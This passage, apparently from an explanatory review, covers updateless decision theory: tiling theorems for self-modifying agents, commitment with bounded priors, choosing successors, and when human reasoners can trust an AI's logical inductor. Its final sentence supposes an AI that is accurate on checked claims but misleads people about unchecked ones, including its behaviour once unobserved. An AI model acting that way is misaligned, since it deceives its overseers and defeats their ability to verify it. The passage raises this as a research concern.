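2. That can't be worth more than the best combination of an ordinary morning action and an afternoon action.
3. The robot may not know which afternoon action belongs to the best combination. By an assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax, it still expects at least as much from its best morning action, given that it will take that afternoon action, whatever it is.
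4. By an assumption called Action Coordination, the robot is certain that this is also the action its rule would select if it considered the afternoon choice alone.
5. The robot is certain that it follows its rule, so it already expects to take that action. Its best ordinary morning action is therefore worth at least as much as soldering.

The robot knows only that it will choose whatever UDT 1.0 selects, and never has to know whether that means turning left or right. The Vingean principle permits this kind of abstract knowledge.

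Faith in Joint Argmax comes close to breaking that principle, though. A simpler assumption, from an earlier version of the theorem, shows why. Leaving out some conditions, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_p\big(u \mid \text{I take the best action}\big) \;\ge\; \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}_p\big(u \mid \text{I take } a\big)$$

Suppose the robot can take one of three routes in the afternoon, and its prior gives them expected rewards of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The assumption requires it to expect at least 0.7 from "whichever route my comparison selects", even if it hasn't worked out which route that is. If it thinks the comparison might go wrong and expects only 0.6, soldering in the third route looks better, so the robot rewires itself. This doubt could be reasonable for a bounded agent. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Even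 if the agent can't foresee its choice, its estimate of how well that choice will turn out must be either as accurate as if it could, or too high.

The limit on self-modification is also severe. A robot that replaces its whole program changes its response to a vast number of observations, so the theorem doesn't cover the Monday-night rewrite. Demski and colleagues think they can relax this limit considerably, but expect some limit to remain for agents that learn. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never gets to see all the consequences.

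Finally, the proof only works for an agent that can reason about its own expectations without contradiction. The self-referential probabilities of Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász would allow this, but no program can compute them.

In all three theorems, self-modifications are a special kind of action and always succeed. Demski's follow-up, *Communication & Trust* (2025), removes this distinction. The agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation. This is more realistic for an embedded agent, but Demski describes it as only an incremental improvement.

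### Commitments made before thinking

UDT relies on the agent's prior. This is a serious weakness for a bounded agent such as a logical inductor, whose early probabilities are almost arbitrary. Such an agent needs to benefit from its later calculations without losing the advantages of commitment.

Demski and colleagues use a variant of counterfactual mugging to show what they want. The predictor's coin is now biased, and the agent starts with every bias equally likely. Before the toss that counts, the agent sees some demonstration tosses. In one version of the problem, if the coin then lands tails, the predictor considers what the agent would have done on heads after seeing those same demonstrations. If the probability of heads, given the demonstrations, is $h$, the agent should pay when

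$$100(1-h) > 10h, \quad\text{that is, when } h < 10/11$$

If all the demonstrations land heads, the agent should pay after eight of them, when $h = 9/10$, and refuse after ten, when $h = 11/12$. After nine, $h = 10/11$, and paying and refusing are equally good. UDT 1.1 follows this policy although it never updates its prior. An ordinary learner would reach the same decision by estimating the bias first and then choosing a policy for the final toss.

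In another version, the predictor pays $100 on tails with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying, averaged over all the demonstrations the agent might have seen. An agent that pays after ten heads therefore also raises its chance of winning the $100 in worlds where the demonstrations came out differently. Tails has a probability of 1/2 across all these worlds, so UDT 1.1 pays whatever it sees.

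To explain the difference, Demski and colleagues divide the expected reward of a choice $\varphi$ among the possible observations:

$$\mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \varphi) = \sum_{o} p(o \mid \varphi)\; \mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \varphi, o)$$

Suppose $\varphi$ is a choice about what to do after one particular observation, and it hardly affects the rewards after other observations or the probability of any observation. Then only one term in the sum changes much, and the agent acts as if it had updated on that observation. It departs from ordinary learning only when its prior connects its choice with those other rewards or with the probabilities.

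Demski and colleagues want a bounded agent to treat the results of its calculations in the same way. But even with Bayesian logical induction, nobody has yet shown which conditions on its prior would achieve this.

*Seeking Collaborators* mentions a limited tiling result by Sam Eisenstat for agents based on logical induction. Under certain assumptions, the agent learns to trust its own choices over a fixed number of steps more than any sequence of actions that an efficient program could list in advance. The agent has to be able to work out the alternative actions, so the result avoids the hard part of the Vingean principle. Extending it to longer periods is difficult because the proof adds one step of trust at a time, and small doubts about each step can add up.

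### Would an agent choose to be updateless?

The tiling theorems concern agents that already use UDT. An agent that uses a different theory might not want an updateless successor. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* gives an example in which Alice, an evidential reasoner, must deploy a successor to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against Bob's successor. Each successor can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can deploy an updateless agent or a "defect-bot" that never pays. She thinks Bob is equally likely to deploy either kind, and that two updateless agents would almost certainly make the same choice.

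Alice's updateless agent would pay, because it calculates that paying $1 brings a 50% chance of $10, an expected gain of about $4. But Alice believes that her choice of successor is no evidence about what Bob or his successor will do. She expects that deploying the updateless agent would cost her $1 without raising her chance of receiving anything, so she deploys the defect-bot.

An agent that is already updateless may face the same difficulty. Its decision to install a policy in its later self may be evidence about different agents than the later self's decision is. For example, a programmer who decides today what an AI system will do in a thousand years may think much as other people do, while the system may by then think more like other advanced AI systems.

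The fairness assumption in the third tiling theorem rules out such cases, because it treats forcing a later action as equivalent to choosing it at the time. Demski replied to Finnveden that this is a big assumption, but that every tiling theorem needs assumptions, so the useful question is when a theory tiles. On this view, an idealised theorem is a check that the theory behaves sensibly in easy cases. If UDT stopped tiling without the assumption but still chose a reasonable successor, Demski would count that as a success.

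This is a fair defence of the theorems as a starting point. It is less useful for predicting whether a particular agent will rewrite itself, because we have to check whether the assumption holds for that agent, and it doesn't hold for Alice.

Another doubt about updateless agents is that they never reweight the worlds in their prior as they learn, so a far-fetched world can affect their choices long after the evidence has ruled it out. Suppose an agent's prior gives 99% to a world with the counterfactual mugging and 1% to a world where an eccentric pays $10,000 to any agent that would refuse the predictor. A policy of paying is worth 0.99 × $45, or about $45, while refusing is worth 0.01 × $10,000 = $100. The agent therefore refuses, even when it can see the predictor in front of it and knows that the eccentric doesn't exist.

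A broad prior such as Solomonoff's includes a huge number of worlds like this. Some worlds would reward the opposite behaviour, but they aren't guaranteed to cancel these out. We could give the agent a narrower prior, but a learner needs a broad one if it doesn't know in advance what kind of world it is in.

LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* accepts that UDT "in some senses, does not learn", and describes a compromise in which an agent changes some of its probabilities without fully updating on its evidence. But if the agent eventually updates on the coin in counterfactual mugging, it will stop paying, and before the toss it has a reason to prevent that. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* likewise uses UDT as a case study to argue that consistency, as a standard for rational agents, can conflict with learning in extreme cases.

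### When should one learner trust another?

According to the mentor profile *Abram Demski*, Demski now gives lower priority to finding a perfect decision theory than to working out when one bounded learner should come to trust another. The new work returns to agents that update and uses two logical inductors, one representing the progress of human science and philosophy and the other the progress of AI. The aim is to find conditions under which people can justifiably trust AI systems, in a model closer to what happens at the leading AI companies.

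The self-trust theorem for logical inductors concerns one reasoner's opinion of its own future prices, so it doesn't answer this question. Two logical inductors that work from the same consistent theory will agree in the limit about every statement the theory proves or disproves, but there is no general bound on how long this takes. They may never agree about the other statements.

A track record could justify some trust sooner. Suppose traders in the human inductor can read the prices set by the AI's inductor. If those prices are reliably better on claims that people later check, a trader that copies them will make money, and the human inductor's prices will move towards the AI's. This works only for claims that get checked. An AI system could be accurate about all of those and still mislead people about the rest, including claims about what it will do once nobody can check its reasoning.
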